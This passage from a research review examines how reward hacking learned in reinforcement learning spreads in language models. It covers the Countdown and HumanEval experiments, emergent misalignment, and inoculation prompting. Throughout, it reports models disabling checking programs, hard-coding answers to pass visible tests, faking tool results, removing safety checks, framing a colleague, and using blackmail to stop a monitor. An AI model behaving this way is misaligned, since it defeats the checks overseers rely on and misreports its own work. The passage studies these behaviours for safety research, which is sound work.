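The models varied widely in how often they cheated. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, even after fine-tuning on the contaminated examples, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time. To test whether these smaller models had been trained on too few exploits, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. A higher share of exploits led to earlier hacking. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about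 80% with all three shares, while Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with the lowest share and roughly 45–52% with the higher ones.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning with no fine-tuning. A fine-tuning set that was 95% honest may have taught it to solve the problems, so the loophole would have raised its reward less. Fine-tuning on good solutions can therefore reduce hacking, while the few bad ones mixed in teach the model an exploit it would not otherwise have tried.

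The examples probably also influenced which exploit the model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's solutions, almost always disabled the checking program, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, left the checking program as it was and changed the target to a number it could reach. The match with o4-mini's method makes it likely that the examples caused the difference, but this comparison alone cannot show that, because the two models also differ in size.

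Fine-tuning gave the models an exploit to imitate, they sampled it during reinforcement learning, and the rewards made it common. This is therefore not a case of gaming spreading to a form they had never tried. The evidence on whether it spreads comes from what the same models did on other tasks afterwards.

### Gaming on ordinary programming problems

Khalifa and colleagues presented HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, in the same two-file format. They showed the model up to three test cases per problem and hid the rest, so a model could game the set-up by writing a program that gives the right output only for the visible tests. They tested three models before any training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning on Countdown.

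Among answers that passed the visible tests, the share that involved gaming rose from 0.03 before any training to 0.38 after both stages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 0.04 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Most of Qwen3-8B's increase came from the second stage, reinforcement learning, which raised its share from 0.03 after fine-tuning to 0.17. On LeetCodeDataset, a harder collection of programming problems, the final shares were lower, at 0.14 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.10 for the other two models.

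The training included no HumanEval problems, so no reward had directly reinforced these answers. The behaviour was not entirely new, since the untrained models already gamed 3–4% of their passing answers. Training on a different kind of loophole made it roughly ten times as common in the two Qwen2.5 models.

### A disposition or a technique?

In the Countdown task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct disabled the checking program. On HumanEval, the models tailored their answers to the visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues infer from this change in technique that the models carried over a general tendency to exploit the reward rather than a particular technique. If so, training on one loophole could make a model more likely to use different ones, including tampering.

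The change in the kind of exploit is partly due to how gaming was measured. The judge was a language model, GPT-5 nano, and its instructions listed two signs of gaming, both ways of tailoring an answer to the tests: copying values from the visible tests, and returning fixed values chosen to satisfy them. The instructions did not mention disabling a test, so the counts cannot show how often the models still did so.

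The two techniques are also more alike than their descriptions suggest. Disabling the checking program meant replacing it with one that accepts any input. In one of the paper's HumanEval examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was supposed to write a program that finds the largest divisor of a number. It instead wrote one that always returns 1, with a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. It had also used the word "override" about the checking program in a Countdown answer.

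A model could produce this answer if it had only learned to write programs that ignore their input and to describe them in these terms. That would fit Tomihari's account of familiar tokens spreading to new contexts. In another example, however, Qwen3-8B listed the visible inputs with their expected outputs. To do that, it had to read the tests and work out what would satisfy them, which goes further beyond the trained technique.

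Random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the rise. It flagged only 3–4% of the passing answers from the untrained models, so it seldom mistook their ordinary code for gaming. It might misjudge the trained models' code more often, since that code could look different.

Khalifa and colleagues compared the judge's labels with those of human annotators. The labels matched in 75–97% of cases, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. With a yes-or-no label, kappa can be at most about 0.53 when agreement is 75%, but the paper reports 0.68 for one comparison with 75% agreement. The annotators presumably chose among several categories, in which case we can't tell from these figures how often they and the judge agreed on whether an answer was gaming at all.

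The rates measure the share of gamed answers among those that pass the visible tests, so they can rise either because models game more or because they solve fewer problems honestly. Suppose an untrained model passes on 80 of 100 problems and games about 2.4 of those 80, a rate of 0.03. If the amount of gaming stayed the same but honest successes fell from about 78 to 4, the rate would be 0.38. A drop that large is unlikely, but a smaller loss of ability could account for part of the increase. In the Countdown task, some models did abandon honest solutions they had been capable of.

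Khalifa and colleagues chose this measure because a model that fails every test would otherwise appear never to cheat. That is reasonable for comparing how models obtain their reward. But the share of all attempts that cheat also matters for judging whether training made an untried act more probable, because it is how often a policy would sample the act.

Countdown and HumanEval are both programming tasks, and much of the HumanEval prompt repeats the Countdown prompt. Both prompts ask for two edited files and tell the model that it earns a reward only if the test passes. Under the kernel account, gaming should spread strongly between such similar contexts, even if the model has learned nothing general about exploiting rewards. A test outside programming would distinguish the two explanations better, and Khalifa and colleagues leave transfer beyond code as an open question. Beigi and colleagues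 did find transfer from code gaming to sycophancy, though with a weaker control.

Khalifa and colleagues ran the closest thing to the control that the curriculum experiment needs, a variation in which they reduced the reward for exploits. Gaming by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell as they increased the penalty. With the largest one, the gamed share of its passing answers was 0.15 instead of 0.38 on HumanEval, and 0.03 instead of 0.14 on LeetCodeDataset. The model and the training problems were the same, so the difference comes from the size of the reward for gaming.

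On HumanEval, about two thirds of the original rise from 0.03 disappeared. The remaining third may have come from the contaminated examples or from a general effect of training. Some of it may still have come from the reward, because even with the largest penalty an exploit earned a quarter of the reward for a correct answer, while a failed attempt earned nothing.

### How an untried act can share steps with a practised one

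Wang and colleagues use the term portable proxy optimization for the idea that a model can learn to pursue whatever an evaluator rewards, even when the task and the loophole change. This could happen if different kinds of gaming share some of their steps. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning might first consider what the scoring checks and then choose an exploit. Training on one task can reinforce the first step, making it more likely on other tasks too.

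Suppose that on a new task a model considers the scoring in 1% of its attempts. It games the task in half of those attempts and in 1 in 1,000 of the others. The overall rate of gaming is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. Now suppose that training on a different task raises that 1% to 30%. The rate becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 15%. Gaming on the new task is now about 25 times as likely, although the model never did it during training and the training did not change what the model does once it has considered the scoring.

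The MATS team's finding that the reasoning came to focus more on users' beliefs and scoring fits this mechanism. But written reasoning does not seem necessary. In the team's fine-tuning experiments, models trained on bare answers still gamed the left-out sets 25% of the time, compared with 35% for models trained on answers with reasoning.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked three abilities while a model learned to game programming tests: judging whether a solution is right, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and working out what the tests fail to check. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on tests that had three known weaknesses. At intervals, they showed solutions to the model and asked it about them, and other models scored its replies.

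The three abilities rose in that order, all before hacking became frequent. By the end of training, 86% of solutions passed the flawed tests but only 12% passed the complete ones. Versions of the model that scored high on these questions but still rarely hacked tended to hack often later. This does not establish that the abilities caused the hacking, because both grow during training. Beigi, Jin and Huang found stronger evidence by removing the directions in the model's internal activations that corresponded to the three abilities. Hacking fell, while the model's ordinary programming accuracy remained largely intact.

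The model could also change its technique. When the researchers blocked some of the weaknesses, it exploited the ones that remained. When they switched to a reward based on the complete tests, it largely stopped hacking, but it could still recognize and reason about the gaps, and hacking returned quickly once they brought back the flawed tests.

This supports the idea that the model learned more than one trick, but it is weaker evidence about behaviours that were never sampled in training. The flawed reward was still in use when the model switched exploits, so any new exploit could earn reward as soon as the model tried it. The switch may therefore be due as much to direct reinforcement as to generalisation from the earlier exploit.

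## How far does the spread reach beyond gaming?

The behaviours measured so far were nearly all forms of gaming. Rewarding gaming might also make a model more likely to do things that aren't scored, such as lying to users or sabotaging safety checks. The first strong evidence that narrow training can affect such different behaviours came from supervised fine-tuning.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a program that contained a security flaw. The requests did not ask for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

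The usual test is eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Researchers ask the model each question 50 or 100 times, and a second language model judges the answers. Betley and colleagues also trained one comparison model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither became broadly misaligned on these questions. The result for the educational version suggests that flawed code alone is not enough to cause broad misalignment, and that it matters whether the answer harms a user who trusted it. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 did misbehave after the educational training if the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts.

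The effect varies a good deal between models. When Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) fine-tuned the open model Olmo-32B on insecure code for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, its average misalignment over six tests rose by only about 4 percentage points, and its answers to the standard questions hardly changed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version of Betley and colleagues' work suggests the effect can also appear in a pretrained model, one not yet trained as an assistant.

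The training data need not involve code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

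These models mostly give harmful answers to harmless questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B with bad financial advice, but saw little change on a standard test of compliance with harmful requests.

In the formula for spread, imitating an example has the same effect as sampling that response with an advantage of 1. Emergent misalignment is therefore evidence that updates on one kind of behaviour can make very different behaviours more likely through shared weights. It is not evidence that reinforcement learning would do the same, because a policy that never writes insecure code cannot be rewarded for it.

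The same limit applies to *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), in which Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned four models on more than a thousand conversations where an assistant games a low-stakes task. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. The trained models gamed tasks they had not seen, including more realistic ones and ones that called for more serious hacks. Some but not all of the models also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring. The gaming in the training examples was harmless, so the models cannot have copied the harmful behaviour from them.

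### Rewarding bad advice

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also used rewards instead of examples. They trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on questions about health, law, car maintenance and programming. A language model graded the answers, rewarding inaccurate answers or insecure code in half of the runs and accurate answers or secure code in the other half. The team repeated the experiment with a "helpful-only" version of o3-mini, which had no safety training.

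The models that earned rewards for wrong answers became increasingly misaligned as training went on. Some also began to write nonsense, so the team reported results from the last checkpoint at which fewer than 5% of answers were incoherent. At that point, many of the models showed substantial misalignment in answers to 44 test questions, most of them unrelated to the training topic. The team counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

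The reward carries little information. A grader that picks the worst of eight answers supplies at most three bits per question, whereas a wrong answer written by another model can supply hundreds. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The sampled answers also carry information about what to reinforce, but the model itself generates them.

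Safety training made little difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became through supervised fine-tuning, but under reinforcement learning, the helpful-only o3-mini became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. We would expect this if the starting policy matters more when the model trains on its own samples. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes safety training as a filter on exploration, since GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that the model generates with some consistency.

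### Rewarding gaming by mistake

Developers would not normally reward bad advice on purpose, but they may well reward gaming that a grader misses. To study this case, the OpenAI team compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, both trained on the same programming tasks. One copy had a grader that overlooked changes to the tests, and by the end of training it tried to game about 80% of the tasks. The other had a stricter grader and almost never tried.

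Both copies scored 0% on the 44 questions. The team therefore tried three tests of subtler misbehaviour:

- **Tool deception:** the model receives questions it could answer only with tools it does not have, and the test counts how often it confidently gives an answer anyway.
- **Oversight sabotage:** the model has to improve something, such as the efficiency of its own software, and could do better by removing a safety check.
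- **Invented facts:** the model receives questions about events after its training data end.

During training, tool deception and oversight sabotage rose in the copy that learned to game and fell in the other. The two copies did not differ in this way on invented facts. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of gamed programming tasks showed all three behaviours more often than a model trained on honest solutions.

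Only the grader differed between the two runs, so this comparison has the control that the experiment on the curriculum of gaming tasks lacked. But there was only one run of each kind, so chance could account for some of the gap. The two behaviours that rose are also fairly close to gaming. A model that claims an answer it could not have found is presenting a failure as a success, and one that deletes a safety check to improve a number is doing much the same thing as it did to the programming tests. Rewarded gaming spread to dishonesty about results and disregard for checks, but not to the malice that rewarded bad advice produced.

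### Attempts with open models

According to independent accounts of a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, models that learned to reward hack on the company's programming tasks also became misaligned in unrelated situations. To test whether this holds for models and training methods that outsiders can inspect, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three built-in loopholes.

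In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described the loopholes, and the prompt did not mention them. All four models learned to hack under most settings in the first version, but only the Olmo models did in the second.

The tests of wider misbehaviour included two scenarios that come up again in later work. In Frame Colleague, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its programme will expand if one more human manager breaks compliance rules, so it could gain by inventing a violation. In Monitor Disruption, a system that could detect misalignment is about to start work, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to stop it. The table shows rates of misaligned behaviour, in per cent, for some of the most misaligned runs. The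 average covers six tests.

| Run | Average | Standard questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, loopholes in prompt | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1 | 18 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, loopholes in prompt | 4.1 | 1.3 | 18 | 4 |
| Olmo 32B, loopholes in prompt | 6.4 | 1.2 | 7 | 27 |
| Olmo 7B, loopholes in articles | 12.8 | 2.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Olmo 32B, loopholes in articles | 6.3 | 2.1 | 9 | 25 |

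A model has no chance to frame a colleague in programming exercises, so the rewards cannot have reinforced that act directly. If learning to hack the exercises makes the model more likely to frame a colleague on this test, the effect has spread beyond gaming.

It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from the hacking. Golechha and colleagues compared each model with a control trained the same way but with the loopholes closed. For Olmo 32B trained on the articles, average misalignment was clearly higher than in the control. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its control had also become slightly more misaligned. Training on the articles alone, before any reinforcement learning, had already made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned. When the team combined the articles with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack but ended up less misaligned than its controls.

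Most of the effect also comes from one test. In the Olmo 7B run that averaged 12.8 across the six tests, Frame Colleague accounts for 65 of the 77 total points. The team concluded that hacking arose consistently but wider misalignment did not.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a more regular pattern in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so a correct program would usually fail and reward went mainly to hacks. The prompt hinted at two hacks: ending the program before the tests run and returning the expected outputs directly. Trained with GRPO, the model reached a hacking rate of nearly 100% in at most 24 training steps.

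Misalignment rose when hacking increased sharply during training. It did not rise in runs that never learned to hack, or in the control condition, which used the same problems with the loopholes closed. Jose and Stastny ran each condition four or five times, so this result is less likely than OpenAI's to come from one unusual run.

The timing fits GRPO, which stops changing the weights once every attempt succeeds by hacking. In a variant where the model first trained on documents that presented hacking as acceptable, misalignment stopped rising when the hacking rate reached its ceiling.

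The two groups used different measures, which may explain part of the difference between their results. Golechha and colleagues found that existing judges marked confused or garbled answers as misaligned, so they replaced those judges with one that counted only clear cases, such as evil intent or deliberate harm. Jose and Stastny averaged ten scores, eight of them from an automated auditor that rated conversations on criteria such as whether the model did something disappointing or deceived the user without prompting. That average would reflect a general loss of honesty that the stricter judge would not count. The two groups also had no models in common.

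### Finding the features behind the behaviour

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched GPT-4o's internal activations for a link between bad car advice and bank robbery. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the activations as a combination of a few directions from a set of 2.1 million. Each direction, or feature, tends to become active on a particular kind of text. The team trained the autoencoder on the kind of text GPT-4o learned from before it was trained as an assistant.

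To find the features responsible for the misaligned answers, they then ran GPT-4o on the 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity increased most. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it would start giving misaligned answers, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models' activations to see whether they would stop. They limited the strength of these interventions so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

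Ten features passed both tests. The strongest, which the team named the toxic persona feature, was active mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Others were active on sarcasm, satire or deliberately bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in this feature's activity perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models the team examined.

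The feature became more active even when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were wrong and the models still scored 0% on the 44 questions. It also became more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to game programming tasks.

The interventions are strong evidence that these features affect misalignment in GPT-4o, because changing the features changed the behaviour. They are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the team found the features in models trained on examples and did not repeat the search in o3-mini. For o3-mini they had only its written reasoning, which mentioned characters such as a "bad boy persona" more often after rewards for wrong answers. A model can also misbehave in separate ways. Adding the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts but did not make its answers less accurate, while adding a sarcasm feature did reduce accuracy.

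### Why a shared feature carries the spread

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it. The other things those characters do also become more likely.

Here is an example of how this could work. Suppose a model answers as an ordinary assistant 99% of the time and as a malicious character 1% of the time, whatever the topic. When asked about cars, the assistant gives bad advice 0.1% of the time and the character 90% of the time. When asked for ways to make money, the assistant never suggests robbery and the character suggests it half the time, so the model suggests it 0.5% of the time.

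Now the model samples a piece of bad car advice and earns a reward for it. If one logit sets the share of answers that come from the character, the update changes that logit by

$$\Delta z_{\text{character}} = \alpha A \, \big[ P(\text{character} \mid \text{answer}) - P(\text{character}) \big]$$

The first probability is the chance that this answer came from the character, which here is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.00099), or about 90%. With step size times advantage equal to 0.1, the character's logit rises by 0.1 × (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.089. The model becomes about 9% more likely to suggest robbery, although no training question mentioned money. The logit for the assistant's own tendency to give bad car advice rises by only about a ninth as much.

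If the assistant knows little about cars and gives bad advice in one answer in ten, only 8% of the bad answers come from the character, and the same reward makes robbery 0.7% more likely.

Some of the OpenAI results are consistent with this. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's unintentional mistakes, such as wrong solutions to mathematics problems and vulnerable functions from real software. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, the misalignment score stayed below 1%. Ordinary writers make honest mistakes, so training on them should do little to strengthen a malicious character. However, Zhang and colleagues found broad misalignment in models fine-tuned on chemistry answers that users of a question-and-answer site had voted down. Fine-tuning on the answers with the most votes also caused it, to a lesser degree, so part of the effect probably comes from fine-tuning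 itself.

Jose and Stastny tested the role of association more directly by creating an association themselves. Learning to hack does not normally change how Llama-3.3-70B reasons about ethics. They trained the model on about 19,000 invented documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, then rewarded it for hacking on the programming problems. Afterwards, it gave consequence-based reasons on ethical questions significantly more often than the original model or the versions trained only on the documents or only to hack.

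No reward in this experiment depended on an ethical answer. The documents linked two traits, and rewards for one then strengthened the other. Of these studies, this one gives the best evidence that reinforcement learning spreads behaviours along associations the model learned earlier, though it tested only one model and one invented link.

### Why training does not find the narrow solution

The calculation assumed that a single logit sets the character's share on every topic. A network could instead learn to give bad advice about cars without changing its other answers. Both solutions fit the training data, which contain only car questions and so don't penalise changes in answers on other topics.

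Several studies find that training favours the broad solution. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues showing that it is much easier to reach than a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports research in which separate fine-tuning runs converge on a shared internal representation of misalignment. In that research, the broad solution also has a lower loss (a better fit to the training examples), is more stable, and has more influence on the kind of text the model saw in pretraining. The model already has a feature direction that makes bad answers likely on every topic, and a single push along it improves the fit on every training example. A narrow solution also needs something that cancels the push on other topics.

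Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. A schedule that led to one should produce a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another run but behaved clearly better on other questions. They found no convincing case, and the largest gap between runs shrank as they sampled more answers. Every run started from the same model and used the same data, so the result is little evidence about other ways of finding a narrow solution.

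### Doubts about a general direction

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a single shared representation. They report that no general direction for misalignment transfers between different misaligned models, that the strength of emergent misalignment depends heavily on the format of the training data, and that the effect differs fundamentally from a change of persona. They describe it as ordinary generalisation, which a direction calculated separately for each dataset can predict.

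This conflicts with the OpenAI finding that one feature rose in every misaligned model. The difference may be because the OpenAI models were all versions of GPT-4o, and most had trained on wrong answers that GPT-4o wrote from similar instructions, so they could share a feature that other misaligned models lack. Both accounts still find that training on one kind of answer changes other kinds, so the disagreement matters less for the question of untried behaviour than it may seem. They differ over whether we could recognise the change by watching a single feature.

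Rao and colleagues found that superficial properties of the data can also produce what looks like a change in values. Wang and colleagues had reversed the misalignment of a GPT-4o model with about 120 examples of secure code, and almost reversed it with a similar number of correct health answers. This would fit a shared feature that training can weaken as easily as strengthen. Rao and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen2.5-14B, where 40 examples of good financial advice sharply reduced misalignment, and later training on bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model could become misaligned again.

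Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on test questions before any fine-tuning, and used them to predict how well aligned its answers to each question would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation between questions. They also found that when the training and test questions overlapped more in the starting model's activations, fine-tuning tended to shift the two in more similar directions. The kernel account predicts this, but the training here was also supervised, and nobody has reported the same measurement for a model that learned from rewards.

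## Does the same rewarded act always spread in the same way?

The prompt around an act can change how far training on the act spreads. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, it did not show broad misalignment on the standard questions. In October 2025 two teams turned this effect into a method called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that requests the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The model then shows less of the behaviour than if they had trained it on the same responses with ordinary prompts.

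### What the instruction changes

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings, all with supervised fine-tuning. In one, they trained Qwen2-7B on Python solutions that returned the output the visible test expected, and added instructions such as one to write code that works only on the provided test case. Models trained with these instructions gamed new problems less often and solved more of them than models trained on the same solutions without the instructions. With two of the four instructions, the model even solved more problems than it had before training, although every solution it trained on was a hack. The team thinks the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python from these solutions.

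Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write any C#, worked much worse, so a difference between the training and test prompts does not by itself explain the result.

The setting closest to the question of untried behaviour used 1,000 arithmetic examples. In each one, a user proposes a correct answer, and the model praises the user, confirms the answer and works through the solution. The examples never show the model agreeing with a mistake, but after training on them, Gemma-2B agreed with users' mistakes more often. Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this effect. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit, so the method can be sensitive to small changes in wording.

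Instructions to praise the user reduced how much the model praised people who were wrong, but most did not reduce how much it agreed with those people. Praise and agreement always occurred together in the training data, yet an instruction could limit the spread of one without limiting the other.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a parallel paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, separated two traits more cleanly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. After normal training, the model also answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals. When they added a statement to the training prompts that the model always speaks Spanish, it answered unrelated questions in English, often still in capitals.

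The team then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, gamed tasks, and answers expressing unpopular tastes in art and music. In all three cases the instruction greatly reduced broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction. A control instruction that described the model as a code writer, but did not mention errors, did not reduce broad misalignment.

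### Why a request can reduce the spread

In the simple policy with shared features, an update is proportional to $\phi_a - \bar\phi$, the difference between the sampled act's features and the policy's average features. An instruction that makes the act likely moves that average closer to the act's features, so rewarding the same act produces a smaller update.

In the version of the earlier example where tampering has features (2, 0), suppose a training instruction raises the probability of mild gaming from 0.1 to 0.9 by adding a fixed amount to its logit, without changing the weights. The policy's mean features become (0.9, 0.1) instead of (0.1, 0.9), so $\phi_a - \bar\phi$ for gaming shrinks from (0.9, −0.9) to (0.1, −0.1). One reward for gaming then raises the log-probability of tampering under the ordinary prompt by 0.028, compared with 0.252 without the instruction.

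The next table follows whole training runs and gives the probabilities under the ordinary prompt afterwards.

| Gaming at start of training, with the training prompt | Gaming at end, with the training prompt | Gaming at end, ordinary prompt | Tampering at end, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no instruction) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 300 in a million |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 18 in a million |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 2.6 in a million |
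| 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.93 | 98 in a million |

A stronger instruction gives more protection because it leaves less for training to change, but this protection weakens with longer training because the weights keep changing after the instruction has had its effect.

Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate instruction produced the unwanted behaviour in the untrained model. In four of five cases, instructions that produced it more strongly tended to work better in training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In preliminary tests on gamed code and toxic Reddit replies, the method seemed to work less well after more training steps. The team attributes this to training gradually overriding how the model first understood the instruction.

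They derive a similar rule for any measurable trait, without reference to features:

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = k \, \big( T^{*} - T_{\text{instructed}} \big)$$

The left side is the change in the trait under the ordinary prompt. $T^{*}$ is the trait's level in the training data, $T_{\text{instructed}}$ is its level in the untrained model when given the instruction, and $k$ is the share of the change that carries over from the instructed prompt to the ordinary one. Suppose the trait is at level 80 in the data and 10 in the untrained model, and the instruction raises it to 70. Training then adds only 10 points under the instructed prompt, and if $k$ is 1, the model ends at 20 under the ordinary prompt instead of 80.

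The rule also predicts that an instruction will prevent the model from learning a wanted trait if it happens to bring out that trait. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both empathetic and playful, with an instruction requesting playfulness. The model learned neither trait well, because playful responses tend to be empathetic anyway. When the responses were playful and brief, an instruction requesting brevity kept the model from learning brevity but barely reduced how much playfulness it learned.

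Tan and colleagues give much the same explanation in words. An instruction to show a trait makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. To test this, they first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals, then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers. The prompt "You are Bob." limited the spread of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak it, so the model was using an association from earlier training. "You are Alice." limited the spread of capitals much less well, and the team could not explain why.

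An experiment with a trigger shows that an instruction added during training has to fit the pattern in the data to give much protection against misalignment. The training data combined 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with an unusual string in the user's message, with 6,000 examples of secure code without the string. The trained model was misaligned when the string was present. An instruction describing the assistant as malicious gave little protection, but one saying it is malicious only when the message contains an unusual token gave a great deal. The first instruction makes insecure code equally likely in both halves of the data, so the model still needs the string to tell them apart.

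### Where the protection fails

Another possible explanation is that the model learns the behaviour fully, but only as something to do when the instruction is present, like the trigger in the last experiment. The update would then be no smaller, but it would be tied to a different context, and similar contexts could bring the behaviour back.

In the calculation above, the instruction protects only by making the act more likely before training starts. But none of the instructions made Qwen2-7B game the tests at all before training, and they still reduced gaming afterwards. Wichers and colleagues think the base model ignored the instructions at first because it had not been trained to follow them. It may have learned during training to game only when told to, which fits the second explanation better. However, their estimates of $k$ for GPT-4.1 mini, from 32 combinations of traits, instructions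 and training data, were consistently close to 1. Changes made under the instruction carried over almost fully to the ordinary prompt, as the first explanation requires. Both mechanisms probably operate, in proportions that depend on the model and the instruction.

Tests with other prompts show that inoculated models keep some of the behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about the security of the model's code could bring back broad misalignment in a model inoculated against it, although the prompt didn't ask for harm. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction and found misaligned answers under various system prompts, including harmless ones. A model that misbehaves when the test prompt repeats the training instruction may simply be obeying a request for malice. Obedience can't explain misbehaviour under a harmless prompt,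 so these results are better evidence of a link to the training context. A test that uses only the ordinary prompt would miss this link.

Inoculation can also make a model easier to misuse. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it increased compliance with requests for the unwanted behaviour. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, followed other kinds of harmful instructions more often as well. Developers also need to know before training which behaviour to name, so the method does little against gaming that nobody anticipated.

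### Inoculation, warnings and penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its attempts in response to the instruction, so the instruction affects which responses are trained on as well as how they are framed. An instruction to exploit a loophole therefore makes the policy sample the exploit. If the policy would never have found the exploit otherwise, inoculation would supply the samples that policy-gradient training needs to reinforce it.

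Khalifa and colleagues tried inoculation in their Countdown task, along with three other remedies. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had picked up its exploit from the contaminated fine-tuning examples. The remedies were:

- an instruction describing the loophole, which they removed for testing;
- a warning not to modify the checking program, in a milder and a stricter wording;
- a penalty that cut the reward for an exploit from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25;
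- fine-tuning the model again without the exploits, then running the same reinforcement learning.

All four kept hacking below 20%, but they differed in how often the model really solved the arithmetic problem.

| Remedy | Hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation | Nearly 100% with the instruction, almost none without it | Low early in training, then a partial recovery |
| Milder warning | Below 20% | About 0.4 |
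| Stricter warning | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Penalties | Below 20%, lower with larger penalties | Kept improving |
| Exploits removed beforehand | Near zero throughout | About 0.78, the highest |

Inoculation probably does harm by leaving the model with little practice at arithmetic. When nearly every attempt at a problem is a successful exploit, almost all of them earn the same reward, so the advantages are close to zero. This does not explain the later recovery. Khalifa and colleagues do not establish why the warnings did so much damage, but the model had few honest solutions to fall back on once it had learned to rely on the exploit.

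Penalties work by changing which attempts count as successes. In a group of eight with one honest correct attempt, one exploit and six failures, raising the penalty from its smallest to its largest value cuts the exploit's GRPO advantage from 1.38 to 0.28 and raises the honest attempt's from 2.03 to 2.56. If no honest attempt succeeds, the exploit is still the best in its group and keeps its full advantage whatever the penalty, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Penalties therefore favour honest work on problems the model can solve, but still reinforce exploits to some extent on the rest.

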